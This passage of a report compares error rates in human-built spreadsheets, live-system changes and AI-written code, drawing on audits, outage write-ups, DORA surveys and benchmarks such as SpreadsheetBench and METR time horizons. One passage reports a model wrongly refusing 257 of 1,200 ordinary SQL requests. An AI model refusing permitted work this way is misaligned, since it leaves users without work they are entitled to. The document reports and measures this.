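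Two spreadsheets from the same organisation contained 66 of the 117 errors, but excluding them barely changes the proportion of errors that had an effect, from 60% to 61% (31 of 51). Counted by spreadsheet, the results were milder than those of the commercial audits. Sixteen of the 25 spreadsheets had an error, and eleven had one that changed a number. At least nine (36%) had a number that was wrong by 5% or more, compared with 91% of Coopers & Lybrand's spreadsheets. Companies that pay for days of auditing probably have larger or more worrying spreadsheets than volunteers do, which may explain the difference.

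All five spreadsheets from one small consulting company were free of errors. Powell and colleagues credit its highly educated staff and a culture that demands excellence. Croll calculates that if a quarter of all spreadsheets are free of errors, the chance that five out of five would be is about 0.1%, and concludes that the company must have had a process for removing errors. The calculation assumes a random sample, but the volunteers chose what to submit and could have picked their best work. The study also doesn't describe how the company checked its spreadsheets, so other firms have little to copy.

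The researchers had the impression that builders took no more care when the stakes were higher, although they did not measure this. One of the best spreadsheets scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where staff would almost certainly have caught a mistake and it would have done little harm. Some of the more error-prone spreadsheets were used by a financial firm to calculate tax liabilities in the billions. Most builders had done no testing. When the researchers asked what had kept them from building better spreadsheets, the builders most often mentioned time pressure.

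### What happened when people read the wrong numbers

Caulkins and colleagues interviewed 45 executives, managers and analysts in companies, government and non-profit organisations about how spreadsheet errors had affected their decisions. They found most of the interviewees through personal contacts, because people may be more willing to admit a bad decision to someone a mutual acquaintance has introduced. The sample is therefore not random, and the answers depend on memory and honesty.

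All but one of the 45 interviewees had encountered errors in spreadsheets. Three-quarters mentioned wrong data, and about half had carried over errors by reusing an old spreadsheet. They disagreed about the consequences. Of the 44 whose answers the researchers could classify, 25 considered errors a significant threat to decisions, ten used spreadsheets to inform decisions but were not particularly concerned, and nine did not use them very directly for decisions. Excluding those nine, 25 of 35 (71%) were worried.

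One large non-profit used a faulty worksheet to calculate returns on investment for several years, and the error affected contracts worth about $10 million. The researchers also heard of managers who had lost their jobs because spreadsheets were poorly checked.

Still, nobody suggested that bad decisions were nearly as common as bad spreadsheets. Caulkins and colleagues attribute the difference to how organisations make decisions. A spreadsheet usually supplies background, such as how much money a project would need, which people combine with their own experience and other information. One financial executive described quantitative analysis as only "the first 75% of a decision". A wrong figure may therefore leave people less well informed without changing their decision.

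Almost everyone, 43 of the 45, also relied on a "sniff test", a quick look at whether the final figures seem reasonable. A significant minority believed that such informal checks caught every error that mattered. The checks may well catch the wildest results. But one analyst found a mistake worth several million dollars by "dumb, blind luck", on the night of a board presentation, after the result had passed many sniff tests. A reference to a blank cell had removed a large part of the analysis. Panko compares the sniff test to drinking whiskey for a cold, and cites studies in which people were not very good at finding errors by judging the numbers. In the laboratory, the incorrect bid of $998 for the brick wall would probably have looked reasonable to anyone who did not know that the answer was $1,373.

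At least eight of the people interviewed described cases in which important spreadsheets got less attention than others because the decision was urgent, the contents were confidential, or a senior executive had done the analysis alone.

The interviews are good evidence that human readers stop some errors before they do harm, but they don't show what proportion, because managers can only describe the errors that somebody eventually found.

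In some organisations, though, the spreadsheet essentially made the decision, for example when spreadsheet-based programs issued bills automatically. Caulkins and colleagues treat this as routine data processing, outside their main subject, but it is the part of the study closest to operational code. A health insurance company told them about a similar case. A database had started to count prescription pills in different units, the spreadsheet that used its figures still assumed the old units, and the company reimbursed too much. Because the payments were automatic, managers had no chance to notice beforehand that the amounts looked wrong. The billing migration failed in the same way. The reassuring part of the interviews therefore does not apply to code that acts by itself.

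### Failures that became public

The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, or EuSpRIG, has kept a list of publicly reported spreadsheet failures for two decades. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, cleaned up and extended this list, and sorted 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026 into twelve categories. They used ChatGPT for a first grouping and then checked and revised it case by case. (Their totals do not quite add up, since they start from 129 cases, set aside ten, and end with 121.)

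Most of the incidents began with ordinary mistakes. Thirty-five were errors in formulas or logic, 19 were data-entry errors, and 17 happened while someone was moving or rearranging data. These 71 cases are spread over the whole period.

In another twelve cases, the damage came from data that was in the file but not visible to the person sharing it. In the most serious case, in 2022, hidden rows in a British Ministry of Defence spreadsheet exposed the details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants, some of them at risk of being killed. The government responded with a secret resettlement programme. Altogether, 32 of the 121 incidents belong to categories in which the calculations could all be correct. An audit that looks only for wrong formulas would miss this kind of damage, and an error rate based on that audit would leave it out.

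The earliest incident in the collection was caused by a missing minus sign. In January 1995 a tax accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund, an American investment fund, was estimating the year's dividend and entered a net capital loss of $1.3 billion in a spreadsheet without the sign. The loss became a gain of the same size, which raised the estimated payment to shareholders by about $2.6 billion. No check in the spreadsheet caught the error, and the fund announced a dividend it did not owe, then had to write to its shareholders to withdraw the promise.

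Fidelity could take its promise back, but the power company TransAlta was bound by the bids it submitted for power contracts in 2003. A trader had misaligned them with a cut-and-paste mistake, which cost the company $24 million. The cryptocurrency company Crypto.com paid out A$10.5 million as a refund after someone typed an account number into the field for the amount. Nobody noticed for seven months, because no step in the process compared the payment with the refund due. In 2026, a shifted row in a spreadsheet caused Sutter County in California to receive about $105 million in state education money instead of $25 million. The county noticed the error and returned the extra $80 million.

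Thorne and Collins conclude that the harm depends less on the type or size of the error than on what people use the spreadsheet for. In these four cases, it also depended on whether someone noticed the error in time to undo the result.

Sometimes people prevent the damage outside any official process. At the racecourse that holds the Hobart Cup in Australia, experienced staff knew that the spreadsheet of starting positions was slightly wrong for one distance, and they corrected for it informally. After they left, nobody made the correction, and the 2026 race was about 37 metres too short.

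The collection gives no rate of damage. It contains only failures that somebody noticed, traced to a spreadsheet and made public, and these tend to be severe cases at large institutions. A rate would also require a count of the spreadsheets in use, which does not exist. Panko cites a study that found 65,806 spreadsheets on the departmental servers of two organisations alone. Nobody knows how many failures never became public, so the collection's total of 121 in three decades does not show that failures are rare.

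The trend over time is not reliable either. The collection has 42 incidents from 2020 to 2026 and only 16 from the fifteen years before 2010, but 28 of the cases Thorne and Collins started from came from their own search for reports published since mid-2024. That search also supplied four of the eight hidden-data cases since 2020, and hidden data is the category they say shows the clearest rise.

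## How often changes to live systems failed before AI wrote them

Someone usually reads a spreadsheet before its errors cause harm, but a wrong setting on a running web server takes effect as soon as the server loads it. Researchers have watched people in a laboratory change the settings of such systems, and companies have published some of their own failure records.

### An experiment with 21 operators

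For *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services* (2004), Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues built a small online auction service modelled on eBay and asked volunteers to maintain it. Two web servers passed customers' requests to five application servers, which ran the auctions and stored their data in one database. A program simulated customers, sending 200 requests a second, and the researchers recorded every command the volunteers typed.

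Of the 21 volunteers, 14 were graduate students, five were professional programmers and two looked after the university department's computers. The researchers classed five as experts, five as intermediate and eleven as novices. Everyone received a diagram of the system and written instructions, and the novices first did a practice task that did not count. In each of the 43 experiments, the volunteer either did routine maintenance or had to find and repair something the researchers had broken.

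| Task | Attempts | Average time | One of the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an application server | 14 | 1 hour | Shutting down both web servers at once |
| Move the database to a faster machine | 8 | 2 hours 20 minutes | Leaving the database administrator's account without a password |
| Upgrade a web server | 5 | About 2 hours | Leaving the new version dependent on the old version's files |
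| Repair a web server that crashes on restart | 8 | 1 hour 20 minutes | Changing settings all over the system |
| Repair application servers that have stopped responding | 4 | 1 hour 30 minutes | Restarting the database for no reason |
| Find a failing disk | 4 | 34 minutes for the one success, 2 hours for the failures | Reconfiguring application servers that worked |

The volunteers made 42 mistakes, almost one per experiment, or about one for every hour and a half of work. Twenty-four were configuration mistakes and 14 were incorrect restarts, such as launching the wrong version when two were installed. Only two of the 14 people who added an application server made no mistakes doing it.

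Three novices described the new application server in the web servers' configuration file but left its name off a list on the last line. The new server started normally but never received a request. The service had spare capacity, so nothing slowed down, and the novices either did not check the logs or checked the wrong ones. A novice and an expert made a more visible mistake in the same file by giving two servers the same name. This crashed the part of the web server that forwards requests, and the service lost 50% to 90% of its capacity. Neither could find the cause, and the researchers showed them after about 20 minutes.

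Experts made mistakes in a large share of their experiments, partly because they did most of the hardest ones. Only experts looked for the failing disk, and three of the four never found it. Two of them saw the disk's error messages in a log and ignored them. Other volunteers trusted messages too much. Some followed a suggestion in a log to raise a limit without considering whether the limit was the problem.

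About three-quarters of the mistakes (31 of 42) had an immediate effect, and 19 reduced the number of requests the service could handle. The other 11 were dormant. For example, one volunteer accidentally made the database's files read-only, which would have mattered only when the database next restarted. The share with an immediate effect is not far from what Powell and colleagues found when they audited spreadsheets with help from the people who built them, where 60% of errors changed a number.

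The participants were mostly students working on a system they had never seen, and the researchers were not trying to measure a representative error rate. Professional administrators know their own systems better, but they seldom have such clear instructions, and their mistakes cost real money, which adds stress.

### Testing a change in isolation first

Nagaraja and colleagues then built a check to catch such mistakes before they reached customers. The operator takes a machine out of service, changes it, and puts it on an isolated part of the network, where simple programs stand in for the rest of the auction service. These programs send the machine recorded requests or copies of live customer requests, and compare its replies with those of a working machine. If the replies match, the changed machine goes back into service with the settings that were tested.

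The researchers wrote scripts that repeated 40 of the 42 mistakes, and the check caught 26. They could not reproduce the other two but judged that the check would have caught them too, so they reported a result of 28 out of 42, or two-thirds. In a further trial, students did eight tasks with the check available and made nine mistakes, and it caught six.

The researchers estimate that ordinary testing, on a separate copy of the system, would have caught only 17 of the 42 (40%), though they did not measure this in a trial. They reason that after such testing, the operator has to make some of the changes again on the live system and can get them wrong the second time.

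The check caught only four of the eleven dormant mistakes. It detected that a web server's list lacked the new application server only when the researchers tested the two machines together. A failed check also didn't show what was wrong. One student spent 35 minutes trying to get an upgraded web server to pass and then gave up, though the faulty server never reached customers.

More fundamentally, the check needs correct replies to compare against, and there may be none when a change is meant to make the system behave differently. The check would have suited the billing migration, because the list of customers to invoice should have been the same before and after. But someone would still have had to think of running the month-end invoices on the isolated copy.

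### The share of outages that changes cause

Records from real services show how much changes contribute to failure compared with other causes. Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson analysed failures at three large internet services in *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* and found that operator error was the largest single cause at two of them. According to Nagaraja and colleagues, operator error accounted for 19% to 36% of the failures in that study.

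Google's figure is higher. Its *Introduction* to site reliability engineering, the company's approach to running large systems, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. That figure covers every kind of change, including changes that operators carried out correctly but that contained faulty code. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* breaks down what triggered outages between 2010 and 2017, based on thousands of postmortems, the written accounts that staff prepare after an incident. Releases of new program versions triggered 37% of outages, releases of new configuration 31%, and hardware 2%.

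The share of incidents attributed to changes depends on how incidents are counted. *Incidents*, an analysis that weights each incident by its effect on customers, attributes only about a third of the total effect to changes, though changes were still the most common trigger.

These percentages are shares of outages, not the chance that a change will cause one. Suppose changes cause 70 of a company's 100 outages in a year. If the company makes 1,000 changes that year, 7% of them cause an outage. If it makes 100,000, only 0.07% do. *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that large cloud services make hundreds of configuration changes every day. The chance that a single change at such a company will cause an outage is therefore probably small, even if changes cause most of its outages.

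### Configuration errors

*An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) covers 546 configuration errors from real use. Customers of a commercial storage system made 309 of them, and the other 237 came from four open-source systems. Depending on the system, 70% to 86% of the errors were wrong values for a setting. Between 38% and 54% of these wrong values clearly broke a rule, such as the required format, so software could have rejected them automatically. The system would accept the rest, but they were wrong in the circumstances. Someone reading a single configuration file would also have been unable to see many of the errors, because 22% to 57% involved settings outside the system under study, some of them on other machines.

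Configuration errors that do not show up when a system starts seem to be especially harmful. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, studied the configuration problems of a large storage company's customers. Errors that stayed hidden at startup made up 48% of all cases but 75% of the most serious ones, so they were more than three times as likely as other configuration errors to be among the most serious.

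This is because many of these settings control backups, error handling or the switch to a spare machine, so the system first uses them after something else has gone wrong. The spare then fails too. In another case, Squid, a program that relays web traffic, had the wrong location for a helper program it used only when archiving its logs. Squid ran normally for days, then hung for more than seven hours, and the diagnosis took 48 hours.

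Xu and colleagues observe that administrators often put new settings into use after little more than starting the system and trying a few simple requests. And in six widely used programs, 14% to 93% of the settings that control reliability features had no code to check them at startup. A tool the researchers wrote to add such checks caught about three-quarters of 58 real dormant errors.

Both studies start from known errors, so neither gives an error rate per hundred settings or per hundred lines of server setup scripts. For those scripts, we have to use the earlier estimate of 2% to 5% per step.

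### The change failure rate

The change failure rate is the share of all changes that fail, so calculating it requires counting the successful ones too. The best-known figures come from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people who build and run software.

The question in DORA's *Survey Questions* is about the main application the respondent works on. It asks what percentage of changes degrade the service and then need a repair, such as an urgent fix or a return to the previous version. Respondents answer with a slider that runs from 0% to 100%. DORA then sorts them into four groups according to this answer and three others: how often they release, how long finished code waits for release, and how quickly they recover from a failed release. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023* (2023) gives these results:

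| Group | Share of respondents | How often they release | Change failure rate | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 18% | Whenever needed, several times a day | 5% | Under an hour |
| High | 31% | Daily to weekly | 10% | Under a day |
| Medium | 33% | Weekly to monthly | 15% | A day to a week |
| Low | 17% | Weekly to monthly | 64% | One to six months |

People wrote most of these changes. When DORA asked how important AI was in various technical tasks, the median score was 2.4 out of 10.

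The average failure rate across respondents is about 20%, and the low group accounts for more than half of that. The average across releases is much lower, because the teams that release most often report the lowest failure rate. If an elite team released 40 times a month, a high team ten times, and the others twice, about 9% of all releases would fail. These release counts are guesses that fit DORA's ranges.

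On the same guesses, an elite team has two failed releases a month and a low-performing team has 1.3. The elite team's customers are probably still better off, because each failure lasts less than an hour, compared with a month or more for the low-performing team.

The rates apply to changes that had already been through whatever testing and review each team did. Without those safeguards, more would presumably have failed.

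Earlier surveys are harder to use because respondents had to choose from six ranges, the lowest being 0% to 15%. *State Of Dev Ops Report*, a summary of the 2019 survey, gives a rate below 15% for elite teams and 46% to 60% for low performers. W. W. Norton's *Measuring delivery performance*, a publisher's assessment of its own teams, uses a DORA table with groups at 0–15%, 16–30% and 46–60%, and none between 30% and 46%. The elite group's 5% in 2023 therefore doesn't show that elite teams had improved, because they may have had the same rate earlier and had no way to report it.

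### How far to trust what teams report

The survey doesn't require respondents to look up their records, so many answers are probably guesses. DORA introduced the slider partly because it suspected that teams now know their failure rates better than they did a decade ago, but it says it has no real way to confirm this.

People tend to underestimate their own errors, as Panko's students did. Software teams probably underestimate their failures too, but they are unlikely to be as far off as the students, because they learn about many of their failures from customers and monitoring systems.

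Managers can make the change failure rate less reliable by turning it into a target. DORA warns that teams will then be tempted to game the figures, and this one is easy to game. A team can decide not to count an afternoon of slow service as a failure, or postpone a repair so that it no longer looks urgent.

Calculating the failure rate from a company's records avoids relying on people's memory, but someone still has to decide what to count. According to Apache DevLake's *DORA* page, the software counts several deployments from one automated run as a single deployment. If one of five fails, the result is one failure in one deployment rather than one in five. DevLake also replaced DORA's threshold for the low group with "anything above 15%", because it was hard to know where a team with a rate of, say, 30% belonged.

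A reasonable estimate is that 5% to 15% of a typical professional team's releases fail, since 82% of respondents were in groups with rates in that range. The low group's 64% failure rate is more doubtful. Some of those teams may really break most of their releases, but some respondents may have misunderstood the question.

### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

A team's usual failure rate is a poor guide to how severe its worst failure will be. Late on 19 October 2025, a fault in conventional automation, not an AI model, cut off access to DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the fault arose and why it spread to other services in the Northern Virginia region.

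A program that uses DynamoDB first looks up DynamoDB's network address in DNS, the internet's address directory. AWS had automated updates to these addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly produced a new plan listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans independently, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. Before starting to apply a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in use.

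That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. While it was still working through its plan, a second Enactor applied a much newer one and began to delete old plans. At the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date. The second Enactor then deleted the old plan, which was now in use. The deletion left DynamoDB's main address empty and prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

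The fault began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had traced it to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25. By then the fault had disrupted EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management system relied on DynamoDB to keep track of its physical machines, and it had lost contact with many of them. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to reconnect to all of them at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue, and the system stopped making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which restored contact by 5:28 a.m.

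A backlog of network settings had built up, so new virtual servers started without working connections. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, regularly test those servers and stop using any that seem unhealthy. They began to remove working equipment, put it back when the next test succeeded, and remove it again. Engineers switched off part of this automatic response at 9:36 a.m. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it began, although DynamoDB had been down for less than three hours.

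Much of the harm came from mechanisms AWS had built to keep its services running: the spare Enactors, the repeated attempts to regain contact and the health tests. A reviewer could easily have approved the Enactor's check, because it compares the right things and fails only if the Enactor is delayed unusually long. Testing would have found the fault only if someone had thought to reproduce that delay.

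AWS turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove and to test EC2's recovery process.

The automation maintained hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so its failure rate per update must have been close to zero before that night and would have stayed tiny afterwards. An estimate based only on how often changes fail would give this outage the same weight as a release that someone reversed in ten minutes.

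### Failures and changes that nobody counts

Companies write up only some of their failures. AWS promises a public account when an event has a broad and significant effect on customers. O'Reilly's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on Google's practice, lists user-visible downtime among the usual reasons for writing an internal postmortem. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting Learnings from Outages* points out that companies also leave out details they do not want customers to know.

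Outage records therefore mostly omit near misses. The eleven dormant mistakes in the auction experiment, about a quarter of the total, would not have appeared in such a record unless something later triggered them. The missing database password might have gone unrecorded until somebody broke in.

The change failure rate has a more serious omission, which is silent damage to data. It counts changes that degrade a service, but a service can respond quickly to every request while storing or returning wrong data, as happened after the billing migration.

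The published failure rates leave out some changes. A company that counts releases has no record of a script that someone ran by hand, like the billing migration. The volunteers in the auction experiment also worked by hand, typing commands and editing files on the machines. Changes made this way usually skip the automated tests that a release has to pass, so they probably fail more often than releases do, and the published rates are probably too low for the kind of change that people make without review.

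## Tests of AI-written code before anyone reviews it

The failure rates that companies report are for code changes that were mostly written by people and had usually passed some tests. Researchers measure how often a model's initial output is wrong by using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers. These benchmarks resemble the spreadsheet experiments, and one of them reuses Panko's wall task.

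### The wall task with AI models

Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave the wall problem to 20 AI models and assistants, with Welsh granite in place of lava rock and prices in pounds. Each had one attempt. The correct bids were £1,934.40 for granite and £1,622.40 for brick, and 16 of the 20 got both right. (Thorne's text mentions five failures, but the results name only four.)

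In 1996, 38% of Panko's students got the task wrong, about twice the models' failure rate of 20%. These models are now out of date, and newer ones would probably do better. The 20% rate may also understate how often the models would fail on an unfamiliar problem, because this one has been in print since the 1990s and may have been in their training data.

Two of the four, Mistral and an older version of GPT-4, bid £2,683.20 for granite and £2,371.20 for brick. Both bids are exactly £748.80 too high. In Panko's version, labour costs 576 including fringe benefits, and adding the 30% profit margin gives 748.80. If Thorne kept the labour figures, these models charged for the labour twice. The right formula and one that would produce the mistake are:

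right: 2 people × 3 days × 8 hours × 10 × 1.2 = 576

wrong: 2 crews × 2 people × 3 days × 8 hours × 10 × 1.2 = 1,152

The wrong version looks reasonable because it includes every cost, the arithmetic is correct, and granite comes out £312 more expensive than brick, as it should. Only someone who goes back to the problem and counts the crews would notice the mistake. Eleven of Panko's students made the opposite mistake by leaving out the second worker.

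The two models also gave the same wrong price, to the penny. The other two that failed, Meta's assistant and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, both gave a different wrong price for brick, £1,996.80. Comparing two models' bids can therefore miss an error, just as comparing two students' bids can.

### Edits to existing spreadsheets

SpreadsheetBench, a set of 912 tasks taken from online Excel forums, is closer to office work. A model receives a spreadsheet and an instruction in ordinary language, edits the file, and passes if every cell in a specified area matches the reference answer. In *Spreadsheet-RL*, which describes this procedure, Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) quote scores of 45.5% for ChatGPT Agent and 20.0% for Microsoft's Copilot, both from earlier versions of these products. They also raised a small open model's score from 12.0% to 23.4% by training it for this kind of work.

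ChatGPT Agent failed about 55% of tasks, while people in Panko's laboratory studies got 3.9% of cells wrong. These rates are not directly comparable, because one wrong cell is enough to fail a task. A person who got 3.9% of formulas wrong would fail 55% of tasks that needed 20 separate formulas. The benchmark does not show whether the models made more errors per formula than people do.

Comparing cells also misses dormant errors. Cheng (2026), in *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models*, gives an example from a company that sells AI tools for spreadsheets. A user has a table of sales in rows 2 to 910 and asks for a formula that lists every product with total sales of more than ten units. The model's formula refers to rows 2 to 910, as the request did, so it works on the current table. If someone later enters a sale in row 911, the formula will ignore it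 without an error message. SpreadsheetBench runs each instruction on several test spreadsheets to catch formulas that work only on the original data, but this works only if the test spreadsheets contain the situation that causes the error.

### Queries that run and return the wrong data

A database query is a request for data written in a formal language, usually SQL. Many different queries can correctly answer the same question, so benchmarks normally run a query and compare its result with that of a correct reference query. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 95 queries for *ESQ-Bench* (2026), which tests queries for Oracle databases. Six matched the reference query word for word, but 75 returned the right data.

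Of the 20 that failed, one did not run. The other 19 ran and returned wrong data, so nearly all the failures were silent. (The benchmark also reports "silent divergence" in 73% of queries, which is easy to mistake for an error rate. All 69 queries in that count returned the right data.)

*DRL* (2026) has a larger sample, in which GPT-4o failed 471 of 1,000 questions and two other models failed almost exactly as many. In 254 of GPT-4o's failures, the query ran but misinterpreted the question, for example by combining tables wrongly or filtering out too many rows. Another 47 queries named a column that did not exist and 38 failed to run for other reasons, so a database would reject these with an error message. The remaining 132 failures include queries that returned the wrong columns. At least 54% of the failures, and perhaps as many as 82%, therefore produced no error message.

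An earlier version of this test had a bug that stopped some queries with a spurious error. Fixing it reduced general execution failures from 93 to 38, but several of the queries that then ran returned the wrong columns.

An invented example shows how combining tables can go wrong. A shop keeps its orders in one table and its deliveries in another, and a manager asks how much each customer has spent on orders that have been delivered. A model writes:

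```
SELECT customer, SUM(amount)
FROM orders JOIN deliveries ON deliveries.order_id = orders.id
GROUP BY customer
```

The second line pairs each order with its deliveries, and the query adds up the amounts for each customer. An order for £100 that went out in two parcels appears twice and counts as £200. The query closely follows the wording of the manager's question, and it gives the right totals on any test data where every order went out in one parcel.

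The overall failure rate depends heavily on the questions. GPT-4o failed 21% of the time in one of these tests and 47% in the other. *GRIPS* (2026) reports that a baseline method failed 484 of 1,958 questions (25%) in one collection and 153 of 276 (55%) in BIRD, a widely used benchmark. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models probably fail much less often.

The large share of silent failures is more likely to persist. A model working as an agent can run its query, read any error message and try again. This removes visible failures first, so silent ones may make up an even larger share of what remains.

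Strict checks around the model can stop more requests before they return anything. In *SemPlan* (2026), about 31% of requests ended in an error when the model wrote SQL directly, compared with 61% to 64% when it had to use more structured formats. These errors are a nuisance but do no damage. The error rates don't measure how many wrong answers still got through. The model also wrongly refused 257 of 1,200 requests when it wrote SQL directly, compared with 22 or fewer for each of the other formats.

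All these tests use queries that read data without changing it. They do not cover shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system), server configuration or repairs to running services. This report has no comparable count for that work, and the query results are the nearest substitute.

The tests do not check for security flaws either, so the failure rates above do not include them. A program can pass every test and still let an attacker in, for instance if it copies whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. Measuring security flaws requires separate tests.

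### Code that passes its tests and still falls short

Benchmarks for larger programming tasks usually rely on automated tests. In SWE-bench, for example, a model tries to fix bugs reported by users of open-source projects, and tests are run on its fixes. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, maintainers of such projects rejected half of the fixes that had passed the tests.

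They rejected the fixes for poor code quality and for violating the projects' conventions. Such fixes may be harder to maintain, but many would presumably have worked, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many contained errors. It does show that these projects require more of their own code than passing the tests. Records from real projects can show how AI-written changes fared after they were merged.

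Newer models can still score high on benchmarks without producing acceptable work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None met the group's standard for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of benchmark results.

### How failure depends on the length of the task

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses their ability as a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, to establish how long each one takes. Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Task length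 is measured in human time, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours.

Horizons have grown quickly. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's results from that year, including 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and found horizons doubling about every 3.6 months.

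Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes METR's curve as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.8. Using that value for all four gives these approximate failure rates:

| Model | 50% horizon | Failures on 30-minute tasks | Failures on 4-hour tasks |
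|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 29% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 23% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 7% | 29% |
| Best public models, November 2026 | up to 27 h | 4% | 18% |

The failure rate on a half-hour task has fallen to about a seventh of o3's. The figures in the table are rough, since β differs between models and the last row comes from different tasks. They still show why a single failure rate for "AI-written code" would be wrong for most tasks and out of date within months.

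### What a horizon at 50% leaves out

METR publishes 50% and 80% time horizons, the task lengths at which a model succeeds at those rates. Even a 20% failure rate is far too high for a script that will run unread on a customer database. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

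The curve gives a rough estimate of the 99% horizon. With a β of 0.8, it is about 1/312 of the 50% horizon, or five minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. With a β of 1, it is 16 minutes for the same model. A team that ran 200 scripts at the 99% horizon in a month would still have about two failures. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, the horizon is 17 seconds with a β of 0.8.

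These extrapolations go well beyond the data and may be too optimistic. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks taking them two minutes. If so, cutting a script from half an hour's work to five minutes' would remove fewer failures than the curve predicts.

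The horizons are also uncertain. METR (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. The improvement is therefore much better established than the failure rate at any particular moment.

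### Whether trying again helps

An average failure rate of 50% could mean that a model fails half the time on every task, or that it always fails at half the tasks and always succeeds at the rest. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the others.

Zhao cites more evidence that failures cluster in particular tasks. In METR's data, repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of sets, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. In another analysis Zhao cites, requiring four successes in a row shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4. The curve with a β of 0.8 implies a factor of eight if all tasks of a given length are equally hard.

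Running a model again is a weak check on its own work, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, though not necessarily with the same mistake.

Splitting up a long request may help more. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of calculations in which each step used the previous result and an entry from a list. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 attempts. When the same chain continued to 48 steps, it got the first 24 right in only 573. If errors are spread evenly, the error rate on those 24 steps rose from about 0.6% to 1.4% per step. A larger open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a similar decline at 48 and 96 steps. Most of the decline in Qwen3-8B seemed to come from the longer lists in the request.

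The formula for human errors, 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ, assumes that the error rate per step doesn't depend on the script's length. These results suggest that this rate can rise with length for AI models, so the formula could underestimate failures in long scripts. But the chains are artificial and the models are small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models writing real code.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) projects that agents succeed at 42% of eight-step tasks and 24% of hundred-step tasks. It bases this on an average reliability of 61% per step, but if every step had that reliability, agents would succeed at only 2% of eight-step tasks. The projections must therefore combine very reliable agents or tasks with very unreliable ones, so the average isn't typical of either group.

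### Work that companies actually delegate

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR says real work is messier, and that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its own researchers use coding agents. The agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on the training of new models, which resembles watching over a live system. They failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

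*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with METR's horizons. In Naam's figures, the 80% horizon for real work is about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's method were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam discusses the objection that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible, and that counting those as failures would shorten the horizons.

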